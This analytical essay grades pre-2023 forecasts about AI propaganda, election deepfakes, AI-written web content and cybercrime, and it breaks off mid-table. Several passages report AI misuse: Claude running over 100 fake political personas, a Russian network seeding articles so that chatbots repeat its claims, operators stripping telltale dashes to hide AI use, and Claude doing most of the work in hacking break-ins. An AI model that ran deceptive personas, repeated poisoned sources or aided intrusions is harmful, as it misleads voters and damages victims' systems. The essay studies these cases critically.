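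Propagandists can get around the bottleneck by placing articles in established outlets, which already have readers who trust them. No Bell published articles across Africa under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. Investigators found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched that of a Russian law student. OpenAI found that the Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026 reached more people through the media than through fake social media accounts. AI was most useful for placing articles because, unlike tweets, they need the approval of an editor, who may reject bad writing.

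### GoLaxy, AI-run accounts and operations nobody catches

Some campaigns may use AI to make fake accounts more convincing as well as to write more text. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy's system collected social media data, built psychological profiles and used DeepSeek to write posts for realistic fake personas. The company had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The researchers also found signs that it had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

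GoLaxy denied running such a network. The documents are strong evidence that a well-connected company wanted to automate tailored propaganda, as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted, but weaker evidence that the effort succeeded. A company may exaggerate what its product can do, and nobody has published figures for how many people the personas persuaded.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used a similar system, run with Claude, to manage more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like, share or do nothing. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted lasting relationships rather than sudden popularity. The Breakout Scale could underrate such a campaign, because it may persuade people without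 producing a viral post or news article.

In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted another AI-assisted network, in which Russian operators ran 968 accounts on X. The case is good evidence that such networks existed before the newest AI agents, but the number of accounts is a poor measure of their influence.

The failures described in takedown reports may also be unrepresentative, because investigators are more likely to catch careless operators. The Russians behind Dark Clark exposed themselves by using ChatGPT to write up their work. An operator who runs an open model privately avoids that risk. By September 2025 the security company Recorded Future had linked more than 300 fake news sites to the network that included DC Weekly, and judged that the network was now running modified versions of Meta's Llama models on its own servers.

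This is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's cases as a fair sample, but it doesn't show that many hidden campaigns are succeeding. A post with millions of views is visible to journalists and platforms whichever model wrote it. Investigators could still fail to trace it to a government, so some successes probably go unrecognised. The argument is strongest for private conversations and small groups, where a campaign could change a few important minds without attracting attention.

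### Writing propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Most forecasters in 2023 considered how propagandists might use chatbots, but not how they might try to influence what other people's chatbots say. Goldstein and colleagues did briefly mention that propagandists might manipulate harmless chatbots, as users had done with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and that researchers were studying ways to "poison" language models.

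The main example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly reposts from Russian state media, officials and influencers. That is about 66 articles per site per day. Yet The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This mismatch led some researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for AI companies' software, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls "LLM grooming".

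The articles could affect a chatbot's answers if a company includes them in a model's training data or if the chatbot finds them in a web search. The second way is easier for a propagandist, because an article can affect an answer as soon as a search engine lists it.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of responses and avoided answering in 18.22 per cent. They corrected the claims in almost all the rest.

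NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or were written as if by a propagandist, so these figures don't mean that a third of ordinary answers about Russia contain propaganda. Other websites had also spread some of the same claims, so a chatbot could have repeated one without using a Pravda article.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less in their audit of four chatbots, where 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. The references tended to appear when reliable outlets had hardly covered a topic, a gap the researchers call a "data void". They found little evidence of successful grooming, though their audit was small.

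The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will sometimes be the only source on an obscure subject, and a chatbot that searches for an answer may then rely on it. Lawfare describes how a claim can also spread through many fringe sites until a chatbot treats the repetition as confirmation. Researchers could test for grooming better by asking chatbots the same questions before and after Pravda published a claim, and by comparing the results for claims found only on its sites with those for claims that had also spread elsewhere.

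### Grading the 2023 predictions

The table applies the five verdicts to the changes Goldstein and colleagues expected. Most of the predictions were hedged and undated, so the verdicts concern the direction of change up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Untestable | Many kinds of people used AI, but nobody knows who would have stayed out without it |
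| Firms that sell propaganda become more important | Partly borne out | Several firms used AI, but the trade was already growing |
| Campaigns become larger | Partly borne out | DC Weekly more than doubled its output, but there is little evidence that audiences grew |
| Existing methods become cheaper | Partly borne out | AI saved work on translation and comments, but costs are unknown and cheaper testing across platforms has not appeared |
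| New tactics emerge | Partly borne out | AI-run personas and chatbot grooming appeared, but little evidence exists of one-to-one persuasion by chatbots |
| Text becomes more credible and persuasive | Partly borne out | Iranian articles got past editors, but AI did not make DC Weekly more persuasive |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Untestable | Undiscovered campaigns leave no record, and AI exposed some of the known ones |

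The first prediction is plausible. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) describes an American site that publishes AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry and appears to be linked to a political consultancy. RUSI, a security think tank, argues in *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?* that AI also makes propaganda easier for pro-Russian hackers and online influencers. But people could already hire writers or buy fake comments before 2022. To judge this prediction, researchers would need a count of influence operations before and after ChatGPT that didn't depend on how hard people were looking for them.

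Goldstein and colleagues predicted more specifically that language models would let propagandists run fake news outlets without plagiarising articles or hiring freelancers. Plagiarism had led an editor to investigate a site run by Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists copied each other. Freelancers hired by other Russian operatives had also become suspicious.

The Iranian writers of 2026 fit this prediction well, but two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed the same year do not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. Investigators sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators of the other campaign, Dark Clark, hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not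 know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the front organisation published was original research by these employees. Real academic work and real staff may still have given the fronts more credibility than generated text could.

The prediction about discovery concerned campaigns that post the same text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that propagandists repeat claims because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. With a language model, propagandists can repeat a claim in different words each time.

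But operators also left new kinds of evidence. DC Weekly published its model's notes, and investigators matched posts on X and Telegram to text that ChatGPT had generated. Some operators learned to hide the signs by asking ChatGPT not to use long dashes, which many readers associate with AI, or by deleting them afterwards. One article on a Ghanaian news site became garbled because someone had removed the dashes without repairing the sentences.

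## Did AI-generated content sway elections or flood the internet?

Most covert campaigns described in takedown reports reached few people. But voters also see AI-generated material from candidates, supporters, pranksters and scammers, and the most serious warnings were about all of this material combined. The warnings peaked just before 2024, when as many as two billion people could vote in national elections.

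That January the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It linked the ranking to the coming elections and said the concern came largely from AI's potential to "flood global information systems with false narratives". According to IISD's *Misinformation, polarization among top short-term risks*, the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in business, government, universities and civil society.

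The respondents rated how severe each risk would be, and their ratings covered misinformation of every kind, so counting deepfakes could not prove the ranking wrong. A fair test needs a narrower prediction, such as that AI-generated falsehoods would change or seriously disrupt several major elections by January 2026.

### What researchers counted in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections. Half of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

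The best-known case was a phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but not enough to stop a political consultant. The savings from AI matter more in schemes that need thousands of different messages, but a list compiled from news stories would probably miss those schemes. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly assessing their own prediction.

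The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election of July 2024 and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told the British parliament that the institute had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result that year. He gave two reasons: there was little AI material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often agreed with it already. The institute relied on published reports and did not run experiments on voters, so it could have missed a small effect.

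Meta had better data on what circulated. Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Britain. Fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post, and they can identify a fake video as AI-made much more easily than a false paragraph, so the figure is weak evidence of how much text from language models circulated. Safeguards may also have kept the share down, since Meta refused 590,000 requests to generate images of leading American politicians in the month before the US election.

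Findings from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific body based in Switzerland, seem at first to contradict this. The panel searched media reports from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found incidents involving generative AI in 80 per cent of those countries. It classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful.

An earlier Alan Turing Institute count, reported by TechInformed, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17 per cent. That count and IPIE's cover different periods, but they probably differ mainly because they use different definitions. IPIE included every reported political use, and candidates and parties were behind a quarter of the incidents. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* gives the total as 215, or about four incidents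 per country over a whole campaign, but wrongly calls them all deepfake disinformation. The "harmful" label also reflects how the media portrayed an incident, and IPIE acknowledges that the effect of AI on a particular election is hard to measure.

### How AI could appear in most elections and change few votes

A country enters IPIE's 80 per cent after a single reported incident, whether ten people saw it or ten million. To change a result, a fake has to reach voters who would otherwise have chosen the other side, and then win some of them over. Suppose a fake reaches a share *r* of voters, a share *u* of those it reaches were going to vote for the other side, and a share *e* of that group switches. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by

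2 × *r* × *u* × *e*

If a fake reaches 10 per cent of voters, a fifth of the voters it reaches support the other side, and 2 per cent of those switch sides, the margin moves by 0.08 percentage points, or 800 votes per million. That could decide a very close race, but almost no national election is that close.

A switching rate of 2 per cent may even be too high. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that canvassing, mail and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Most voters in such elections already have a party and plenty of information. AI fakes also compete with falsehoods that need no technology. Two of the biggest false stories of the 2024 American campaign were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes.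 Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either.

Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, reached a similar view after comparing elections in several countries. In Taiwan, deepfake videos spread hoaxes about the outgoing president, and Microsoft called the operation the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. People quickly exposed the operation. AI was more common in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where candidates used it for their own messages.

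### Slovakia, Romania and Ireland

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the most often cited exception. Two days before the vote, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Experts judged that it was probably AI-generated. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer then beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.9 to 18.0 per cent.

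For the recording to have decided which party came first by moving voters directly between the two, about 2.5 per cent of all voters would have had to switch within two days, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. That is possible, but no survey shows it. The exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which some commentators pointed to, are poor evidence of the deepfake's influence. Pollsters interview people who have already voted, so anyone the recording had swayed would have reported the changed vote. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that the attention to one recording hid more important causes, such as low public trust and politicians who spread falsehoods themselves.

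The clearest recent case of online manipulation disrupting an election is in Romania. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential vote, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The agencies' reports mainly concerned networks of accounts and paid influencers. The campaign reached millions of people, which propagandists using language models have generally failed to do.

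In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video could have lost her some votes, but she still won with about 63 per cent. The Alan Turing Institute lists attempts to reduce turnout, financial scams and more sophisticated disinformation among the new threats in the 2025 elections.

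### The American midterms of 2026

In the United States, AI advertising went from almost nothing to a normal campaign tool in two years. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending on AI ads at $137 million by mid-October 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that this money went to 220 ads, and that spending in the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The project called its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a later total of $187 million and reports that 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. That total is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected for all ads.

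Some of the AI videos were crude fabrications, including one that showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". More than 70 per cent of the videos carried no notice that AI had made them, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

These campaigns paid to put their fakes in front of voters, so they didn't have the trouble reaching people that a network of unknown accounts has. Yet the Republicans did badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas.

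The headline is stronger than the result supports. An American president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the Republicans might have lost more without the ads. Campaigns also have most reason to attack the opponents they fear, so we'd expect strong candidates to attract many deepfakes even if the deepfakes did some damage. A better test would randomly assign voters to see either an AI ad or an ordinary attack ad with the same message. The midterms do rule out an overwhelming advantage for the side that uses AI ads.

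### Did fakes make people doubt what was real?

A fake can do harm without convincing anyone if people stop believing genuine material. OpenAI warned of this in March 2023, and *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same worry before the midterms. In a 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, British adults who watched a misleading deepfake of Barack Obama were more likely to be uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

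Politicians can also exploit this doubt by dismissing a true story as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had seen it on video. The video result was encouraging, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common.

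During the 2024 British election, some users could not tell whether material was authentic. Stockwell describes a real candidate whose profile picture looked edited. People accused him of being an AI invention, and he then received abuse. Such cases show that suspicion can harm people, but nobody has separated AI's effect on public trust from the effects of polarisation, scandals or a changing media. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

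### Where the 90 per cent claim came from

In April 2022, before ChatGPT, Europol's deepfake report *Facing reality?* stated that experts expected as much as 90 per cent of online content to be synthetic by 2026. Its source was a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a writer on deepfakes. The number appears to go back to Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video. He had suggested that synthetic video might make up as much as 90 per cent of all video within three to five years. His guess about video thus became an expert estimate about all online content, and after ChatGPT appeared, many people repeated it as a police forecast about text.

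Nobody can measure all "online content", which includes private messages, videos and decades of old pages. New web articles are easier to sample. Graphite, a search-marketing company, took 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and ran them through an AI detector. The AI share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, reached about half in November 2024 and then levelled off. Graphite reported that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles and missed 0.6 per cent of AI ones. With the correction used earlier for spam, a measured 50 per cent becomes

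(50 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2) = 48 per cent

The sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Many news publishers block its crawler, so the true share of AI-generated articles may be lower.

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, got a much higher figure in April 2025. It found some AI-generated text on 74 per cent of 900,000 new pages, but only 2.5 per cent were written entirely by AI. The web could be fairly close to 90 per cent AI-generated if a page with one AI-polished paragraph counts, but it is far below that under a strict definition.

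Another popular claim, that 57 per cent of text on the web is AI-generated, comes from a misread paper. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found that 57 per cent of the sentences in their collection existed in at least three languages. They took this as a sign of machine translation, which is much older than chatbots.

Counts of published pages also don't show how many people read them. Graphite found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results. If half of new articles are AI-written but only 14 per cent of those that Google shows are, a typical AI article is about six times less likely to appear there than a human one (50/50 divided by 14/86). Graphite's figure covers articles people could find through Google, whether or not they opened them.

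### What persuasion experiments found

Experiments suggest that AI text can be very persuasive, but low exposure would still explain the election record. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein, the lead author of the January 2023 forecast, and four colleagues tested articles by GPT-3 on 8,221 Americans. Among those who read no article, 24 per cent agreed with the propagandists' main claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read real Russian or Iranian propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions and discarded bad drafts, GPT-3's articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

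Two much larger projects, published in December 2025, tested persuasion through conversation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in real elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*). The first row of the table gives the rise in the share of people who agreed. The other rows give movement on a 100-point scale of support or agreement.

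| Experiment | Participants | What people met | Immediate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and four colleagues, 2024 | 8,221 Americans | An article by GPT-3 | 19 percentage points |
| *Nature*, United States | 2,306 | A chatbot for the opposing candidate | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| *Nature*, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | The same | About 10 points |
| *Science*, Britain | 76,977 | A chatbot that the researchers had optimised to persuade | 15.9 points |

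People can move along a scale of support without changing their vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will still vote for the other one. The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where voters knew both candidates well.

In the *Science* trials, a conversation with GPT-4o was about 41 per cent more persuasive than a short message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Packing the conversation with factual claims was the most effective technique. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 argument. The most persuasive configurations were less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the optimised chatbot's claims were false or misleading.

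In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read or to talk. A campaign has to find people who will spend several minutes arguing with its chatbot. If 2 per cent of its target voters do so, the chatbot moves them by ten points and 40 per cent of that shift lasts until election day, the average shift across all target voters is 0.08 points. An opposing campaign can also run a chatbot. Including the cost of reaching people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also judged that ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

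Voters' habits limited their exposure to chatbots in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. In separate records of conversations, people mostly asked factual questions and seldom asked whom to vote for. In an audit of basic questions about how to vote, chatbots' answers were about 92 to 95 per cent accurate, though less so in Spanish.

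That could change quickly, because a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In another survey, reported by Xinhua, about 40 per cent of respondents had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Consultants now advise candidates on how to influence what the models write about them. A slant in such answers could reach millions of people who never chose to talk to a political chatbot, and researchers would have no viral video to count. IFES's *Brave New Ballot* is right that the 2024 record is no reason to be less vigilant. That record covers mostly fake images, voices and videos, and few voters that year had long political conversations with a model.

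### Verdicts on the warnings and the sceptics

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made falsehoods change or seriously disrupt several major elections by January 2026 (the testable version of the Forum's warning) | Not borne out | Several independent reviews found no national result that AI had clearly changed |
| False text leads people to doubt true information (OpenAI, March 2023) | Partly borne out | Confusion and false accusations occurred, but nobody has measured a wider loss of trust due to AI |
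| As much as 90 per cent of online content is synthetic by 2026 (Europol, April 2022) | Untestable as worded; not borne out for wholly AI-written articles | About half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-written in 2025, and the share had stopped rising |
| Synthetic media form a large proportion of online content by 2026 (UK government, October 2023) | Borne out for new web articles | The same measurements, although "could" made the forecast very safe |
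| Generative AI does not greatly increase the misinformation that people read and believe (the testable version of the sceptics' forecast, October 2023) | Borne out for 2024; untestable so far for 2026 | AI's share of known misinformation was small in 2024, but nobody has measured what the midterm ads did to beliefs |

The sceptics were most accurate about the quantity of misinformation. Their argument is less reassuring about conversations with chatbots, because it relied partly on people giving little attention to political messages, and someone asking a chatbot questions is attentive.

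## Which forecasting habits led to errors?

The reasoning behind individual forecasts explains the errors better than a general leaning towards alarm or calm. Sceptics were right that AI would not flood voters with effective misinformation, while more worried forecasters correctly expected propagandists to adopt it quickly. The NCSC erred in both directions in one report, expecting a noticeable rise in attacks too soon but also thinking AI would do little to help intruders move around a network.

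### From one demonstration to a forecast

During a call about risks to the upcoming 2024 American election, someone asked how hard it would be to fake an automated phone call from a politician. A NewsGuard manager with no training in audio editing made a fake recording of the president before the call ended. The manager said in Nieman Lab that it took less than five minutes and was free.

This was accurate about how easy such fakes are to make. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire cost about as little. But one easy fake isn't evidence of how many people will make them or how many voters will believe them, and researchers later found little sign that fakes had changed any national result. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess". The Information published a reply from a group of campaign technologists who expected subtler effects.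 They had worked on digital strategy for hundreds of campaigns, so they knew how much besides making content goes into reaching a voter.

The gap between ability and harm is just as wide in hacking. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published studies explain how AI's hacking skills would lead to social harm, or how much harm to expect.

A demonstration becomes more informative when someone compares it with what offenders could already do. Europol's workshops in 2023 made no such comparison, although the agency acknowledged that ChatGPT's information was already online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a technology adds to what existing tools already pose. They were writing about open-weight models, but their six steps suit any forecast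 of misuse:

1. Name the offender and describe what he or she would do.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without the new technology.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the harm or defeats those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in all but one, which concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A study of spear phishing, for example, described its low-skilled offenders clearly but did not examine whether their AI-written emails would get past email services' filters. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with gaps can still be right, but it can't show on its own that the risk has grown.

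Forecasters can also err by assuming that AI will add little where offenders already succeed without it. NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* explains that most ransomware attacks exploit poor basic security rather than use sophisticated techniques. An AI agent can therefore help gangs without being brilliant, as long as it finds those weaknesses cheaply, as agents did in autumn 2026. A fair comparison of attacks with and without AI has to include their price as well as the skill they take.

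### When free writing saves very little

Goldstein and colleagues expected automated writing to make propaganda campaigns larger. One of them, Musser, estimated the savings in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser used press reports about pay and quotas at Russian operations to put the average cost of a human-written post at about 44 cents. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70 per cent. Musser also warned that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts or finding ways to distribute their posts than on writing them.

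The Russian site DC Weekly more than doubled its output with AI, but there is little evidence that propagandists' audiences grew as much.

A simple calculation shows how much the other work matters. Suppose writing takes a share *s* of the labour behind each successful fraud, and AI makes the writing free. Each fraud now needs only 1 − *s* of the original labour, so the same gang can commit more frauds by a factor of at most

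1 / (1 − *s*)

The shares in this table are invented.

| Share of labour spent on writing | Greatest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

If AI saves only part of the writing, the gain is smaller. If it saves 70 per cent, which is Musser's best case, and writing is 20 per cent of the work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.16.

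These are upper limits if AI doesn't make the messages more persuasive, because the gang may not find more victims or more ways to launder money. Europol's warning about fraud on a much larger scale could be right only if *s* was high or AI made the messages more persuasive, and Europol estimated neither.

The formula also helps to explain why some people later expected too little. *s* is the share of the work that AI can take over, and it grows when a model can do more than write. If that share rises from 5 to 90 per cent, the limit rises from 1.05 times to 10 times. Someone who correctly concluded that chatbots would change little could therefore be badly wrong about agents.

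### Numbers about something else

In 2023, people could bet play money on Manifold's question *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* before 2025. It later resolved No. One commenter began with a business column's projection that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, but that figure covered all cybercrime and didn't show how much would involve AI.

People who read Deloitte's forecast for all American fraud as a forecast for AI fraud made the same substitution. Security companies' data can still be useful, and Barracuda's emails are the best available evidence on AI-written spam. But a large number from a vendor is little use to forecasters unless it measures what they are forecasting.

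### Which skill does the offender lack?

In October 2023 the UK government wrote that generative AI allowed "potentially anyone to pose a threat", and that it would almost certainly let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them. But "less sophisticated" attackers lack different skills. Chatbots could write good English for a fraudster who ran an efficient business but wrote the language poorly. They were a poor substitute for the programming skill that a teenager fluent in English might lack, because a beginner couldn't tell when the code was wrong.

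Up to July 2026, the forum studies broadly found that AI made deceptive messages much easier to produce, but that the people who gained most from its help with programming could already program. The government's prediction was reasonable for many kinds of fraud but too broad for hacking. It would have been easier to get right and to assess if the government had named the skill each kind of offender lacked.

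### Why agents caught forecasters out

The NCSC assumed in its January 2024 forecast that AI would see no significant breakthrough. It still expected phishing to improve "as models evolve", and gave nearly even odds that expertise, equipment and money would become less important as better models spread. But it mostly pictured a better tool for writing and advising, whereas agents carry out the work themselves. This is why its largest error concerned movement inside a network.

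In its next forecast, in May 2025, the NCSC dropped the assumption and warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on its scale means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent. The NCSC couldn't say what the surprise would be, but the warning gave readers a reason not to rely on the forecast for too long.

Goldstein and colleagues had been more explicit about progress in January 2023, writing that any forecast had to allow for it. They expected models to become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to run, but did not foresee the type of work models would be used for. They chose to study text because researchers had given it less attention than fake images and video, AI-written text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to text generation was spreading quickly. These were good reasons to limit the paper's scope, but the focus on text also directed attention to posts and articles.

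The fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in 2026 shows what this can miss. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how Russia-linked operators used ChatGPT to build an institute with research papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Some of those experts worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published the article. The institute's posts reached few people. AI mainly helped the operators make the institute look respectable and do the office work this involved. Similarly, few forecasts about fraud included fake job applicants.

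### What a quiet year can tell us

At the end of 2024 many commentators concluded that fears about AI and elections had been exaggerated. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) attributed the small effect largely to technology that was "still not advanced enough". If that was the reason, the 2024 result is weak evidence about later elections, because image generators keep improving. Arguments that demand for misinformation is limited and that voters rarely change sides are better grounds for expecting AI to have little effect on the next election.

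In December 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users, in *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), whether anyone would report before 2025 that an AI system had broken into another computer on its own. They gave this a probability of 5 per cent, and it didn't happen. The forecast was sensible because only three weeks of the year remained, but it would have been a mistake to apply the same low number to 2025. Hacking changed quickly, and that year Anthropic reported that Claude had done most of the work in a series of break-ins, though people still directed it.

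How much should one quiet year reassure us? Suppose we think it equally likely that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. Our overall estimate is then 27.5 per cent. A year without an attack is more likely if the true risk is low, so the probability that it is low rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) = 66 per cent

Our estimate for the next year falls only to about 21 per cent, and even this assumes that the technology stays the same.

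There is also a delay between when an AI model can do something and when many criminals use it. Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage model of criminal innovation. A new technique needs the right preconditions, and criminals must overcome barriers to entry and find a way to expand. They then face bottlenecks, defenders and finally competition with each other. A more capable AI model may remove only one of these obstacles.

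Forecasters who ignore the delay can predict a rise in attacks too early or fail to expect one. The rise that the NCSC predicted became visible about eight months late. Anyone who treated the criminal forums' complaints about AI as a forecast would have been reassured until July 2026, only weeks before the rise began.

### "Could" and the Brier score

The British government predicted that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. This prediction has a date, but no probability and no definition of "large". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) tells analysts to avoid this kind of wording, including statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because it implies a judgement without making clear what the judgement is.

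A stated probability allows a numerical grade. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 95 per cent chance scores 0.0025 if it happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, a convenient benchmark.

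Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming 95 per cent to sound more confident would worsen the expected score to about 0.27.

The next table scores four judgements from the NCSC's January 2024 forecast. It uses 95 per cent for "almost certain" and the midpoint of the official range for each other term. Three judgements have more than one reasonable reading, so the table gives scores for both a generous and a strict reading.

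| NCSC judgement | Probability | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the number and impact of attacks by January 2026 | 95% | Any increase counts: 0.0025 | Defenders must notice the rise by then: 0.9025 |
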